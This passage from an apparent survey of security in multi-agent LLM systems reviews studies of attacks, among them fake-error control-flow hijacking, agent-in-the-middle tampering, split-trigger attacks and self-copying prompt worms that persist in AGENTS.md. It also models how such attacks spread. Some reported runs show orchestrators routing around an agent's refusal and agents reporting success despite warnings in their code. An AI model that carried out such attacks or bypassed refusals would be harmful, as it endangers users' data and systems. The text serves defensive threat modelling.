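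The second agent still adopted wrong answers when it answered once by itself before seeing the draft, and an instruction to put the evidence first did not reduce the problem. Withholding every draft lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points on tasks where the draft had been right. These figures are not attack success rates, because the mistakes in the drafts were mostly the first model's own and an attacker could choose a more convincing falsehood.

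### A false error that redirects the work

Triedman and colleagues call their attack, which relies on laundering, control-flow hijacking because it changes which agent acts next and what that agent does. In the simplest case, a user asks the system to show a file containing a fake permission error stating that the reader must run the file to get access. The code agent runs the file, and the program inside gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

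The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, changing the default settings as little as possible. In AutoGen they used three orchestrators: Magentic-One, which has a task ledger; Selector, a hub without a ledger; and Round Robin. In Crew AI they used the default orchestrator, and in MetaGPT they used Data Interpreter, which runs code in a notebook. All the models date from 2024.

In the main test, the user asked the system to open a web page, which led the agents to download a hostile file and then open or run it. The researchers combined three fake errors with two wordings of the user's request and ran each combination ten times. The table shows how often the hostile code ran.

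| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI, default | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper reports average success rates across models of 45 to 64 percent for the five systems, but the averages for AutoGen seem to be wrong. The three AutoGen rows above average 67, 70 and 77 percent, while the paper's averages for them (58, 64 and 58 percent) match its separate results for files already on the computer. The two sets of averages were probably swapped, which would make the highest average 77 percent.

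Some attacks failed because the agents did not retrieve the web page, rather than because they resisted the attack. When the researchers asked for a harmless page in the same way, the Gemini models retrieved it only 86 percent of the time. Success rates also varied with the form of the attack. When a single page contained both the fake error and the hostile code, attacks on AutoGen succeeded about 20 percent of the time on average, while a screenshot of the redirecting page worked 27 to 36 percent of the time. Stealing data took more steps than taking control of the computer. With GPT-4o in every role in Crew AI, a hostile web page led to data theft in 27 percent of attempts.

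The researchers compared these results with two other ways of getting the systems to run hostile code. Three published wordings for indirect prompt injection, which openly command the agent to do something else, worked 0 to 1 percent of the time. When the user asked directly for the hostile action, GPT-4o never carried it out and GPT-4o-mini did so 6 percent of the time, but the Gemini models complied in about 40 percent of attempts. A developer who had tested GPT-4o only with direct requests would have concluded the system was safe.

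Triedman and colleagues conclude that hijacking is a different attack from indirect prompt injection, but under the broader definition used here, it is a form of indirect injection. The near-zero baseline shows that fake errors worked where open commands failed. The baselines do not isolate the effect of using several agents, because none of them gave the same fake errors to a single agent with all the tools.

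### When one agent refuses

In several runs, an agent recognised the danger and the system ran the hostile code anyway. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-executing agent ran it.

In a Crew AI run, the orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to find a safe way to read it. It created a dummy file, read that, and realised this was not what the user wanted. It then ran the original file. In other Crew AI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

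These cases all arise because an orchestrator that is trying to finish a task can treat a refusal like any other failed step and try another route. A warning inside the code doesn't help if the orchestrator decides what to do from the status report. Triedman and colleagues do not report how often such cases occur, so the cases show only that one agent's refusal does not reliably protect the system.

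The example assistant has the same weakness. If C refuses to send customer data to an unfamiliar address, O may ask R to open a web page whose address contains the data. A threat model should therefore list every agent that can reach each sink. An objective such as "no customer data leaves through C" would miss this route. The confidentiality objective stated earlier covers it because it also includes R's web addresses.

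### Do models trust other agents more than users?

People often explain such attacks by claiming that models trust other agents more than they trust users. Much of the support comes from Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*. They tried to make agents install a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. The hostile text came from the user, from a document the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document.

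Two versions of the paper give very different figures for the share of models that ran the program.

| Source of the request | Earlier version, 17 models | Current version, 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| User | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| Retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| Another agent | 82.4% | 100% |

In the earlier version, models resist hostile prompts from users most and those from other agents least. In the current version, more models are vulnerable to users than to documents, and nearly as many are vulnerable to users as to other agents. The figures are higher partly because the researchers now tried six hostile prompts on each model and counted it as vulnerable if any of them worked. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, counts as vulnerable to users although only one of the six prompts succeeded. If each prompt is counted separately, about three-quarters of the attempts from users worked, compared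 with about four-fifths of those from another agent.

Some models did show a large gap. Llama 4 ran the program for none of the six prompts from the user and for four of the six from another agent. But the two tests differed in more than the sender.

The wording also changed. The user's prompts surrounded the command with strange spelling and urgent demands, or told the model to ignore everything it knew. The other agent passed on the command without this suspicious text. In no test did the user send the plain command, so the results cannot show whether the model trusted the agent more or was suspicious of the wording. In the earlier version, the prompt in the direct test also told the model to check whether the text was malicious and to run it only if it was safe. That instruction alone could explain part of the gap.

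The agents' standing instructions also differed. Both agents were asked to do tasks securely, but only the agent that received a request from another agent was told that other agents call on it "to complete specific operations". Its developer had therefore authorised those requests. An agent that carried one out was doing its job, and C would be useless if it refused O's requests.

A further test by Lupinacci and colleagues reversed the ranking. They gave three models a tool that could only check whether a computer answers on the network. Hostile commands attached to the computer's address could still get through when they came from a user or a document, but not when they came from another agent, because the receiving model passed only the address to the tool. When the researchers replaced the tool with a file-search program that can also run commands, the attack through another agent worked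 on all three models. The danger of a request from another agent therefore depended heavily on the receiver's tool.

A clean test would send the same words to the same model, with the same tools and instructions, and change only the name of the sender. Gong and colleagues ran a test close to this for wrong answers, presenting the first agent's draft as a teammate's work, as unverified tool output, or with no source. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the label made no detectable difference, and for two of the models they could rule out a difference of more than five percentage points. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the style of a text can outweigh its tag. However, the experiment did not include a user as the sender, and adopting a wrong answer is a much smaller step than running a hostile program.

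Paul and Nandy's results also suggest that agents do not place special trust in other agents. In their tests, attacks succeeded more often through messages between agents than through text from users, but most often through text from tools.

*The Troy Moment* (2026) tested newer models in a different way, by giving agents tasks that required a forbidden edit. Some agents learned that another agent had made such an edit, either with or without being punished, and others received a forged authorisation. A model that the paper calls Sol made no forbidden edits in either condition involving another agent. Where a model's behaviour did change, the paper attributes it to the forged authorisation combined with the agent's instructions, rather than to the other agent's example. Following an example differs from obeying a request, so this does not repeat the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues,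 but it does suggest that apparent permission matters more than another agent's involvement.

The claim that models trust agents more than users therefore remains unproven. The experiments show only that a model that refuses a command in one setting may run it in another. The right fix depends on the cause. If models especially trust other agents, training them to be as wary of agents as of users might solve the problem. If they are obeying requests that their developers authorised, the developers also have to limit what each agent may request and what the receiving agent's tools can do.

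### Messages altered in transit

An attacker who can change messages between agents does not have to deceive the agent that writes them. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests such an attack, called agent-in-the-middle. The attacker intercepts the messages sent to one victim agent but controls nothing else. It knows the task but not how the agents are connected or which models they use.

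The attacker uses its own language model to read each intercepted message and write an instruction that suits the victim's role. When the next message arrives, the model assesses how well the last instruction worked and revises it. The victim, though not itself malicious, then passes the attacker's influence to the other agents in its reply.

In one test, the attack aimed to make a group of GPT-4o agents shift the letter of their answer to a multiple-choice biology question. In AutoGen, it worked 93 percent of the time when the agents formed a chain, but only 44 percent when all three could write to each other. The researchers suggest that discussion gives honest agents a chance to object. In another test, the attack aimed to give a program an extra function that scans the names of the computer's files and folders. It worked 83 to 96 percent of the time on a standard set of programming problems,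 across all arrangements of the agents. The extra function leaves the requested program working, so the other agents have less reason to reject it. A reviewing agent that checks only whether the code does its job would also miss the extra function.

The attack worked better when the victim spoke later. In the group where everyone could write to everyone, the attack on the biology questions succeeded 44 percent of the time when the victim spoke second and 95 percent when the victim spoke last. A late message leaves the other agents little time to object. In the example assistant, W writes the draft after the other agents have finished, so the edge from O to W needs as much protection as the edges near the incoming mail. The success rate in the same group also rose from 14 to 44 percent as the attacker's model became more persuasive, claiming more expertise, offering more evidence and taking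 a firmer tone.

He and colleagues also attacked two systems that imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain and had no step for checking messages, the unwanted function got into the final program in at least 76 percent of attempts, whichever agent was attacked. In ChatDev, attacks on the agents playing the chief executive and the product officer never worked, while attacks on the technology officer and the programmer worked 45 to 69 percent of the time. ChatDev sets a goal and an expected output for each phase, and only the technology officer and the programmer take part in writing code.

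Fixing the form of each output therefore seems to limit what an altered message can do. But the zeros are only for attacks that tried to add a particular function. An attacker who altered the chief executive's messages might still change what the company decides to build, which this test would not have counted as a success.

The attack requires access to the channel, and an outsider has none while the example assistant's five agents run on one machine. If the company moved C to an outside provider, the messages between O and C would cross a network, and the threat model would have to include this attacker. Signing the messages would let the recipient detect any alteration.

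### Two harmless parts that combine

In all the attacks described so far, a careful reader could find something suspicious in a single message or document. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied an attack that splits the hostile content between a trigger phrase in the user's request and text added to the hidden instructions of an outside agent, such as one that a supplier has tampered with. Each part is meant to look harmless alone, and the attack works only if the phrase reaches that agent.

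Suppose C sends shipment tables to an outside agent for currency conversion. The agent's supplier has added a rule telling it to request the customer's full record, for checking, whenever a row contains a certain reference format. A stranger then uses that format in a complaint, and the reference ends up in a table. The outside agent requests the record, and C passes the request on to O. Someone inspecting the complaint would see an ordinary reference number, and someone inspecting the rule might take it for a routine check.

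The attack depends on how the orchestrator divides the request and where it sends each part. In the model used by Arif and colleagues, a part that concerns a customer account reaches the compromised agent with probability α, or α + ρ if it also contains the trigger phrase, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of success is then roughly

P(the phrase reaches the agent) × P(the hidden instructions take effect).

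If α is 0.4, ρ is 0.3 and the hidden instructions take effect 80 percent of the time, the attack succeeds with probability (0.4 + 0.3) × 0.8 = 0.56. Without the phrase's added effect, the probability would be 0.32.

The experiments compared four conditions: neither part present, only the phrase, only the hidden instructions, and both. With both parts, the success rate averaged 23 to 33 percent across three arrangements of agents, depending on the model. After the researchers optimised ρ and the positions of the phrase and the hidden instructions, the averages rose to between 60 and 65 percent. Filters that check prompts or outputs for harmful content caught some of the original attacks but far fewer of the optimised ones, because the filters inspect each text separately.

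These rates are weak evidence about real systems. The main tests used small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and counted an attack as successful when the agent printed a marker word. The attacker supposedly cannot change how the orchestrator routes requests, yet the optimisation sets ρ, part of the routing rule. A real attacker would have to find a phrase that happens to have this effect. The hidden instructions were also less harmless without the phrase than the paper claims, since in some optimised set-ups they still produced the marker in 20 to 50 percent of runs.

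The underlying idea still matters for a threat model because it shows a gap in the usual search for attack paths, which starts from one entry point and follows the text to a sink. In the currency example, the path from the complaint carries a reference number, and the path from the supplier carries a rule that does nothing by itself. An analyst who checks each path separately could judge both safe. To find the attack, the analyst has to ask which sources of text can meet in one agent's context, and what an attacker who controls two of them could do. An agent that reads from six sources has 15 pairs of sources to check, so the analyst might start with the agents that hold private data or can send it out.

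## Prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent

An ordinary injected instruction tends to stop spreading after a hop or two. R may obey an instruction in an email, but its report to O describes the result and usually omits the instruction. A self-copying prompt avoids this by including an instruction to reproduce the whole prompt in the agent's output. Each agent that obeys becomes a new source, so the attacker doesn't need to know how many agents there are or how they are connected.

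### The parts of a self-copying prompt

Lee and Tiwari divide a self-copying prompt into four parts by function. The takeover makes the agent drop its own work. The task gives each agent a job suited to its role, so the same text works on a reader, a database agent and a coder. The carried data is the part of the text where agents add what they find. The copying part makes the agent pass on the whole text, including the data collected so far. When the aim is to deceive the user, the last agent skips the copying, so the user sees a malicious link but not the text that produced it.

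Normally each agent in a chain applies a different function to the previous agent's output, so N agents turn an input x into f_N(…f₂(f₁(x))…). Once the prompt has spread to every agent, they all apply the same function g, and the chain computes g(g(…g(x)…)). Lee and Tiwari call this "recursive collapse".

To steal Halden's records from the example assistant, such a prompt would have to get from R through O to D, then back through O to C. That would take four usable copies, written by R, O, D and O again. If each copy succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed in 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of attempts, and each additional hop would lower that rate further.

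### Prompt Infection

Lee and Tiwari's experiments date from 2024 and used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so their success rates are now mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because it isolates the effect of copying. The researchers wrote 120 user requests involving mail, PDFs or web pages and combined them with scams, manipulated content and malicious links to make 360 pairs of request and attack. They ran each attack in two versions, one that copied itself from agent to agent and one that only made the first agent repeat an instruction to the second. They tested systems where every agent saw the full message history and systems where each saw only part of it.

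When agents could see each other's full histories, the copying version succeeded about 14 percent more often than the non-copying version with GPT-4o, and about three times as often with GPT-3.5. When they could see only partial histories, the copying version's success rate fell by about 20 percent, but the non-copying version rarely got past the second agent. Copying matters most when agents see little of each other's work, because a shared history already shows the attacker's text to every agent.

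Data theft, which needed at least three agents to cooperate, was an exception. When agents shared their full histories, the self-copying prompt did better with three agents, but with more agents the non-copying version did better by an average of about 8 percent. The researchers suggest that reproducing the prompt further burdened agents that already had a complicated job. An attacker who knows that agents share their history may therefore do better with a simpler prompt.

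GPT-4o, the stronger model, was not safer overall than GPT-3.5. When attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the prompt in 66 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9 percent. GPT-3.5 more often copied the prompt incorrectly, did nothing or made some other error. But once GPT-4o accepted the prompt, it carried out the task and copied the text more accurately than GPT-3.5 did.

The researchers also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. One agent started with the prompt in place of its normal instructions, so the experiment tested how the prompt spread but not how it would first enter a town. The prompt reached every agent in about 4.7 turns in the town of 10, 6.3 in the town of 20 and 10.7 in the town of 50. Growth was roughly logistic, fast at first and slower once most agents with the prompt were meeting others that already had it. Because agents talked in pairs,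 the number with the prompt could at most double each turn, so reaching all 50 would take at least six turns.

This spread depended on the agents' memory. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. GPT-4o rated the attack text's importance at 1.94 out of 10 on average, so other memories ranked higher and the spread stopped after three turns. When the researchers added a sentence aimed at the rating model, the average rose to 10. Agents then kept recalling the text, and each recall renewed its recency score. If a harness lets a model rate text from untrusted sources, those sources gain some control over what its agents remember.

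### Tagging messages as agent-written

Lee and Tiwari tested a simple defence called LLM Tagging, in which the harness puts the sending agent's name before each message so the receiver can tell it from a user's request. Tagging alone reduced the attack's success rate by only 5 percent, which is unsurprising given Ye and colleagues' later results on tags.

Combining defences worked much better. Tagging plus an instruction never to modify the user's request reduced the success rate to 3 percent. Tagging plus marking, which inserts a special symbol to distinguish agents' text from users' text, reduced it to zero. Marking alone had also stopped every attack at first, but the rate rose to 76 percent after the researchers revised the attack prompt to neutralise the symbol. They report no similar attempt to defeat the combination, and they acknowledge that automatically generated prompts can get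 past such defences. The zero success rate is therefore weak evidence that the combination would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

Tagging would help the example assistant even less. D receives messages only from O, so O's name would appear on both genuine requests and copies of the attack. A more useful tag would record who wrote the original text, but R loses that information when it summarises an email in its own words.

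### Mail assistants and a million chatting agents

Earlier in 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi had shown how a self-copying prompt could pass between different people's assistants. Their attack, Morris II, starts with an email to someone whose assistant stores messages and retrieves them when drafting replies. When the assistant later retrieves the hostile email, it copies the attack text into its reply, along with private details from the mailbox. The recipient's assistant stores that reply and can then spread the prompt in the same way.

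IBM's Korean-language article *생성형 AI 시스템을 표적으로 삼는 악성 AI '웜'을 개발한 연구진* reports that the researchers tried the attack on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA in a controlled setting, but not on any publicly available mail assistant. They also made a version that hid the prompt in an image. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the attack on Falcon3, a model from December 2024, and found that it still worked.

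In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) spread an image instead of text. Each agent kept an album of recent images, and the agents chatted in random pairs. In each chat, one agent sent the other an image from its album with a question, and the other saved the image. The researchers altered one image so that agents would pick it regardless of what they planned to discuss, and would then ask and answer harmful questions. They put it in one agent's album, and after 27 to 31 rounds it had affected almost all of a million agents. They calculated that reaching almost all of a billion agents would take about 14 more rounds.

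The model never had to reproduce the image, because the harness passed on the same file each time. Lee and Tiwari therefore do not count the attack as self-replicating. The difference matters to a defender because a harness copies a file exactly, while a model may garble text it has to repeat. The million agents were also an unusually easy target, because they all ran on the same model, LLaVA-1.5, with different names and personalities. An image tuned to one model might not work in a population that uses several.

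Morris II, Prompt Infection and Agent Smith all tested real language models, but in mailboxes, office systems and simulated towns that the researchers built. The results show that models will pass on content designed to spread, but not how far it would spread in software that people use.

### Worms that survive a restart

By 2026 researchers were testing self-copying attacks on agent frameworks in everyday use. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw without modifying its code. At the start of each session, OpenClaw loads several text files into an agent's standing instructions, including AGENTS.md, which contains working rules that the agent can edit.

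The attack begins with a message in a shared chat that persuades an agent to add two entries to AGENTS.md. One is a startup step that carries out the attacker's task in every new session. The other is a rule to pass the attack on whenever the agent does something visible in a shared channel. The agent therefore no longer needs a memory search to retrieve the text. In all 90 tests, the entries were still there after five restarts.

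Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on five models, none of them made by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They counted a trial as successful only if the agent saved the text, carried out the task after a restart and passed the text on. Overall, 63 percent of trials succeeded, with rates ranging from 40 percent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent for Minimax-M2.5. Allowing an infected agent up to three attempts on each target raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 54 to 78 percent.

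The researchers also used Minimax-M2.5 to test chains of up to five hops.

| How the text reaches the next agent | Success, five models | Success, Minimax-M2.5 | Mean chain length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link to the attacker's web page | 51% | 66% | 4.1 hops |
| A skill from a public marketplace | 82% | 91% | 4.8 hops |
| A message the infected agent writes out | 55% | 96% | 3.0 hops |

With Minimax-M2.5, the written message was the best way to infect the next agent but produced the shortest chains. The model rewrote the text at each hop, and a coordinator's order could become a suggestion from a peer. A web page or skill stays the same however many agents use it, but defenders can stop further infections by removing it. They can't do this with a written message because it has no central copy.

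The success rate understates the spread, because some agents passed the text on without carrying out the attacker's task. Zhang and colleagues call these agents "asymptomatic carriers". Agents passed the text on in about 73 percent of all trials, ten points above the full success rate. When the researchers restricted which commands agents could run, full success fell to zero, but agents still passed the text on 70 percent of the time. Monitoring only for harmful commands would have missed this continued spread.

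The example assistant's five objectives have a similar gap. If W copied the attack text into a letter to Halden, the letter could infect Halden's assistant without revealing another customer's data, changing the refund or affecting what O, D or C did. The company would need a sixth objective, that nothing it sends out contains instructions for other people's agents.

Running OpenClaw's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that discards file changes when the session ends, stopped the attack completely because the attack depends on a lasting change to AGENTS.md. None of the 82 public configuration files the researchers analysed had the sandbox enabled. Such a sandbox would not stop a prompt that spreads within a single task without writing to any file, as Lee and Tiwari's did.

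The attack also worked on a second framework, Hermes Agent, after the researchers adapted it to pass a security scanner that had blocked the original. It succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials, compared with 91 percent for the skill attack on OpenClaw using the same model. All the agents in the main experiment ran on one computer, with a program relaying their messages, and no people were in the chat to notice strange requests. The paper's estimate of the spread among 40,000 agents comes from a mathematical model, not an experiment.

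Prompts can also spread through shared code. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration worm for AI coding assistants that uses git repositories, which store code and its history, to persist and spread. If C worked on a repository with other companies' agents, its threat model would need edges to and from that repository.

### Crossing platforms, and the danger of reading

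*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) tested whether an attack could spread from one framework to another without changes. It used three open-source frameworks, whose names were withheld while the developers worked on repairs. Each framework regularly wakes its agent to check a file of pending tasks. In the attack, an agent saves hostile text in such a file, reads it at the next check and posts a message containing it to a shared channel, where another agent picks it up. Chains of three hops worked within each framework and across frameworks, with no human action needed after the first message.

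Zha and Wang also tried to reduce the fading that shortened Zhang and colleagues' chains. One model wrote candidate prompts, another summarised and paraphrased them as agents would, and a third judged whether the result could still persist and spread. The optimised prompts survived better than ordinary ones, though they give no figures. Defenders should not rely on summaries to weaken an attack.

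According to the paper, reading can be more dangerous for an agent than writing. Access rules usually treat reading as a threat to secrecy and writing as a threat to integrity. But hostile text in a file has no effect until a model reads it, after which it can influence everything the agent is allowed to do. The danger arises when an agent under the attacker's influence writes to a file, and an agent later reads that file and takes a consequential action. The write and the read may be days apart, and each may be legitimate.

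A test with different permissions partly supports the claim. An agent that could not write files still passed the attack on in messages, but the attack did not persist. When the agent could write files but not send messages, the attack persisted without spreading. The researchers did not test an agent that could write but not read, so they did not measure whether reading or writing is more dangerous. The idea is older than the paper suggests, since the Biba rules treated reading untrustworthy data as a threat to integrity. For the example assistant, this idea means that R's ability to open mail is a risky permission, even though opening mail changes nothing.

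Agents obeyed the attack more often when a framework put the saved text in the user's message than when it put it in the developer's instructions, but Zha and Wang describe the rates only as "high" and "lower". They found 31 places where saved text could re-enter a model's context, 26 in the user's message and five in the developer's instructions. The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed 100 percent of the time, without saying how many attempts this covers. These experiments are good evidence that the attacks are possible, but not of how often they would succeed.

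### Beyond the laboratory

There is little evidence on self-copying prompts outside research. IBM says that nobody had found Morris II in the wild. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of the attack it analyses, but that attack also requires a hidden instruction, a later trigger and widespread destruction, so a prompt that only copied itself would not have counted. Agents that pass a prompt on without visible effects could also easily go unnoticed.

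Some reports of "AI worms" describe other kinds of attack. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) studies malware that uses a language model to examine each computer, choose a way in and install a new copy of itself. In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on models that copy their weights to other devices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the large model GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model on all eight emulated devices in four of five trials, through a port the researchers had deliberately left open. Because these attacks break into computers, closing ports and fixing software flaws can stop them, but these measures do little against a prompt that travels in messages the agents are supposed to read.

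*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that an attacker can also reach many agents without any copying between them, through a widely installed component or a broadcast message. If the company gave all five agents of the example assistant the same hostile skill, they would all be exposed at once, and a defence that looked for copied text in their messages would find nothing.

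## Estimating how far an attack spreads

The graph shows where hostile text can go, but not how often it gets there. In a system of five agents, the chance that an attack gets from an entry point to a sink matters most. In a population of thousands, whether an attack keeps reaching more agents or dies out also matters, and predicting that takes a different calculation.

### Multiplying along a path

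On the path R → O → C, suppose that a hostile email gets R to mislead O in 40 percent of attempts, and that O, once misled, gets C to run the attacker's code half the time. The attack then succeeds in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of attempts. The success rate for a longer path is likewise the product of the rates for each hop.

Multiplying the success rates of two hops gives the exact chance that an attack passes both only if the second rate comes from attempts in which the first hop succeeded. Testers often measure each hop separately, with different hostile texts, and multiply the averages. This assumes the hops are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next.

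Agents built on the same model violate this assumption, because wording that misleads the model as R will probably mislead it as O too. Suppose half the attacker's emails are well written and pass the two hops with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, while the other half pass with probabilities of only 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.5, but the attack now succeeds 29 percent of the time, because the same emails do well at both hops. An attacker who learns to send only the well-written emails succeeds 56 percent of the time.

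Using a different model for each agent may limit an attack's spread less than one would hope. Khan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Agents Under Siege*, tuned hostile prompts to Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and then tried them on others. The prompts succeeded 74 percent of the time on Llama-2-7B, 71 percent on Mistral-7B and 68 percent on Gemma-2-9B. All three models are old, and the prompts were meant to make them write forbidden text rather than misuse a tool. Still, the similar success rates are a reason not to count a second vendor's model as an independent barrier.

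The leak tests by Liu and colleagues show how much hops can differ along one path. The researchers gave private details to the agent at one end of a chain of six Llama-3.1-70B agents, then moved the attacker further and further away from it.

| Hops between the two agents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of details the attacker recovered | 21.8% | 13.5% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

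An analyst who applied the first hop's rate to all five hops would have estimated that the attacker recovered about 0.05 percent, which is too low by a factor of 26. The first hop's rate was low partly because the target often kept the details to itself. Once the target had revealed them, each further hop preserved about half.

When an attack is written for the whole path, even fewer attempts can fail between agents. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) planted text where an agent with outside contact would read it, to get a different agent to run a command. With GPT-4o agents in Magentic-One, the first agent passed on a harmless but irrelevant command in 64 percent of attempts when the text was on a web page and 74 percent when it was in a file. In a chain, the last agent carried out such a command 50 percent of the time, so most attempts that got past the first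 agent also got past all the others.

Several paths can lead to the same sink, and an estimate of the chance that at least one succeeds has to treat the compromise of any node they share as a single event. In the variant with the notes store M, the paths R → O → C and R → M → C both depend on R following the email. If R does so in only 40 percent of attempts, the two paths together cannot succeed more often than that. Suppose the paths succeed with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. Treating them as independent would give a combined probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, which is above the 40 percent limit.

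### Adding up pairs of agents

Jamshidi scores pairs of agents instead of paths. The score for the influence of agent i on agent j is

P_prop(i, j) = ψ_ij × χ_j

where ψ_ij is how much j depends on i's messages and χ_j is how susceptible j is. The propagation risk of a system is the sum of these scores over all pairs of agents that take part in the task. Suppose O's dependency on R is 0.8, C's dependency on O is 1, and both receivers have a susceptibility of 0.5. The two pairs score 0.4 and 0.5, so the risk on the path R → O → C comes to 0.9, although an attack along it succeeds only 20 percent of the time.

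This sum is not a probability, and it would exceed 1 with a few more edges. It also doesn't account for where the attack enters or where a path breaks. If O stopped accepting anything from R, the email could no longer reach C, but the sum would fall only to 0.5 because it still includes the edge from O to C. A system with a score of 0.9 from R to O and 0 from O to C would have the same sum, even though the attack could never reach C.

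The score could serve as a rough measure of how much the agents rely on each other, but it is unknown whether the score predicts the spread of an attack. Jamshidi's formula for selecting agents does not include the score, so the reported results do not test this.

Liang and colleagues' model starts from an entry point and gives each agent a contamination value between 0 and 1. At each step, an agent's value rises by an amount that depends on the average contamination of the agents that write to it, raised to a power p. In tests on Magentic-One, the model predicted fairly well which agents the hostile text would affect more, but it overestimated the size of the effect.

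The averaging works poorly for systems like the example assistant. O receives messages from four other agents, so if only R is contaminated, the average is 0.25. With p = 1.4, the first step then gives O a value of only 0.14. But Triedman and colleagues found that a single false error report can be enough to redirect an orchestrator. Averaging is better suited to an agent that weighs several opinions than to one that acts on the latest report.

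### Whether an attack keeps growing

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, the mean number of further cases that one case causes early in an outbreak. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, apply the idea to a false claim that spreads through a group of agents. At any moment, each agent is in one of four states:

- **Susceptible:** the agent's active record contains neither the claim nor a correction.
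- **Exposed:** the agent has received the claim but has not repeated or used it.
- **Infectious:** the agent states, uses or passes on the claim as true.
- **Corrected:** the agent has explicitly rejected the claim and still has the evidence against it.

An exposed agent either rejects the claim or adopts it and becomes infectious. An infectious agent may later correct itself. A corrected agent becomes susceptible again if it loses its evidence, perhaps because the harness clears its context. A susceptible agent can also check the claim before receiving it and move straight to corrected.

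If all agents and edges are alike, the mean number of new infections per edge is τ × q. Here τ is the mean number of times an infectious agent sends the claim along the edge before correcting itself, and q is the chance that the receiver is susceptible and adopts the claim. For example, if an agent repeats a claim to each neighbour twice an hour and corrects itself after 15 minutes on average, τ is 0.5. If 80 percent of receivers have no correction yet, and 75 percent of those adopt the claim, q is 0.6. The mean is then 0.3 new infections per edge.

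The rest depends on the graph. Each generation of infections moves one step along the edges, so growth depends on how fast the number of walks increases with their length. In the example assistant, R can start one walk of one step, four of two steps, four of three and 16 of four. The number quadruples every two steps, which amounts to doubling at each step. This long-run growth factor is the spectral radius ρ(A), the size of the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix A. The reproduction number for an error is then

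R_err = q × τ × ρ(A)

A new claim tends to die out if R_err is below 1 and to spread if it is above 1. The critical value of q × τ is therefore 1/ρ(A), which has the same form as the classical epidemic threshold in *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026).

For the example assistant, ρ is 2, so the critical value is 1/2. If the store M lets every agent reach every other in one step, each walk can continue in four ways, so ρ rises to 4 and the critical value falls to 1/4. With the figures above, adding the store would raise R_err from 0.6 to 1.2. If M is instead drawn as its own node, so that passing through it takes two steps, ρ is about 3.4 and R_err is almost exactly at the threshold.

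A small system can be unsafe even when its reproduction number is below 1, because the attacker only needs to reach one particular agent once, and the attack doesn't have to grow to do that. Without M, an email that has taken over R would affect O 0.3 times on average and C 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 times one step later. If a stranger sent 200 emails that each took over R, about 18 would reach C, even though R_err is only 0.6.

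The model of Niu and colleagues also describes an error rather than a deliberate attack. It keeps q fixed, but an adaptive attacker rewrites the text after each failure, which raises q. An estimate of q based on the agents' ordinary mistakes would probably be too low for a deliberate attack.

### Reproduction numbers in practice

Using a single value for every edge is a simplification because agents differ. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an example with two classes of agents and invented values. Networked agents write shared state or messages, while tool agents are more isolated but read some of what the networked agents produce. Each entry is the mean number of agents that one affected agent compromises before someone removes it.

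| From \ To | Networked agents | Tool agents |
|---|---|---|
| Networked agents | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Tool agents | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within each class the number is below 1, so an outbreak confined to one class would die out. Together the classes have a spectral radius of 1.09, so an outbreak can grow because each class reinfects the other. Halving the between-class figure of 0.40 would lower the spectral radius to 0.96 without changing spread within either class. The paper also warns against confusing this calculation with the path graph, which shows only whether spread is possible.

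Published reproduction numbers can depend heavily on assumptions. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang and colleagues estimate a reproduction number between 21 and 32 for their attack on OpenClaw. They measured the success rates in experiments but assumed that each agent has five active contacts per cycle and that people or programs clean up 5 percent of infected agents per cycle. If the clean-up rate were 50 percent, the same formula would give 1.6 to 2.4. The attack would still spread, but a modest further improvement in defence might stop it.

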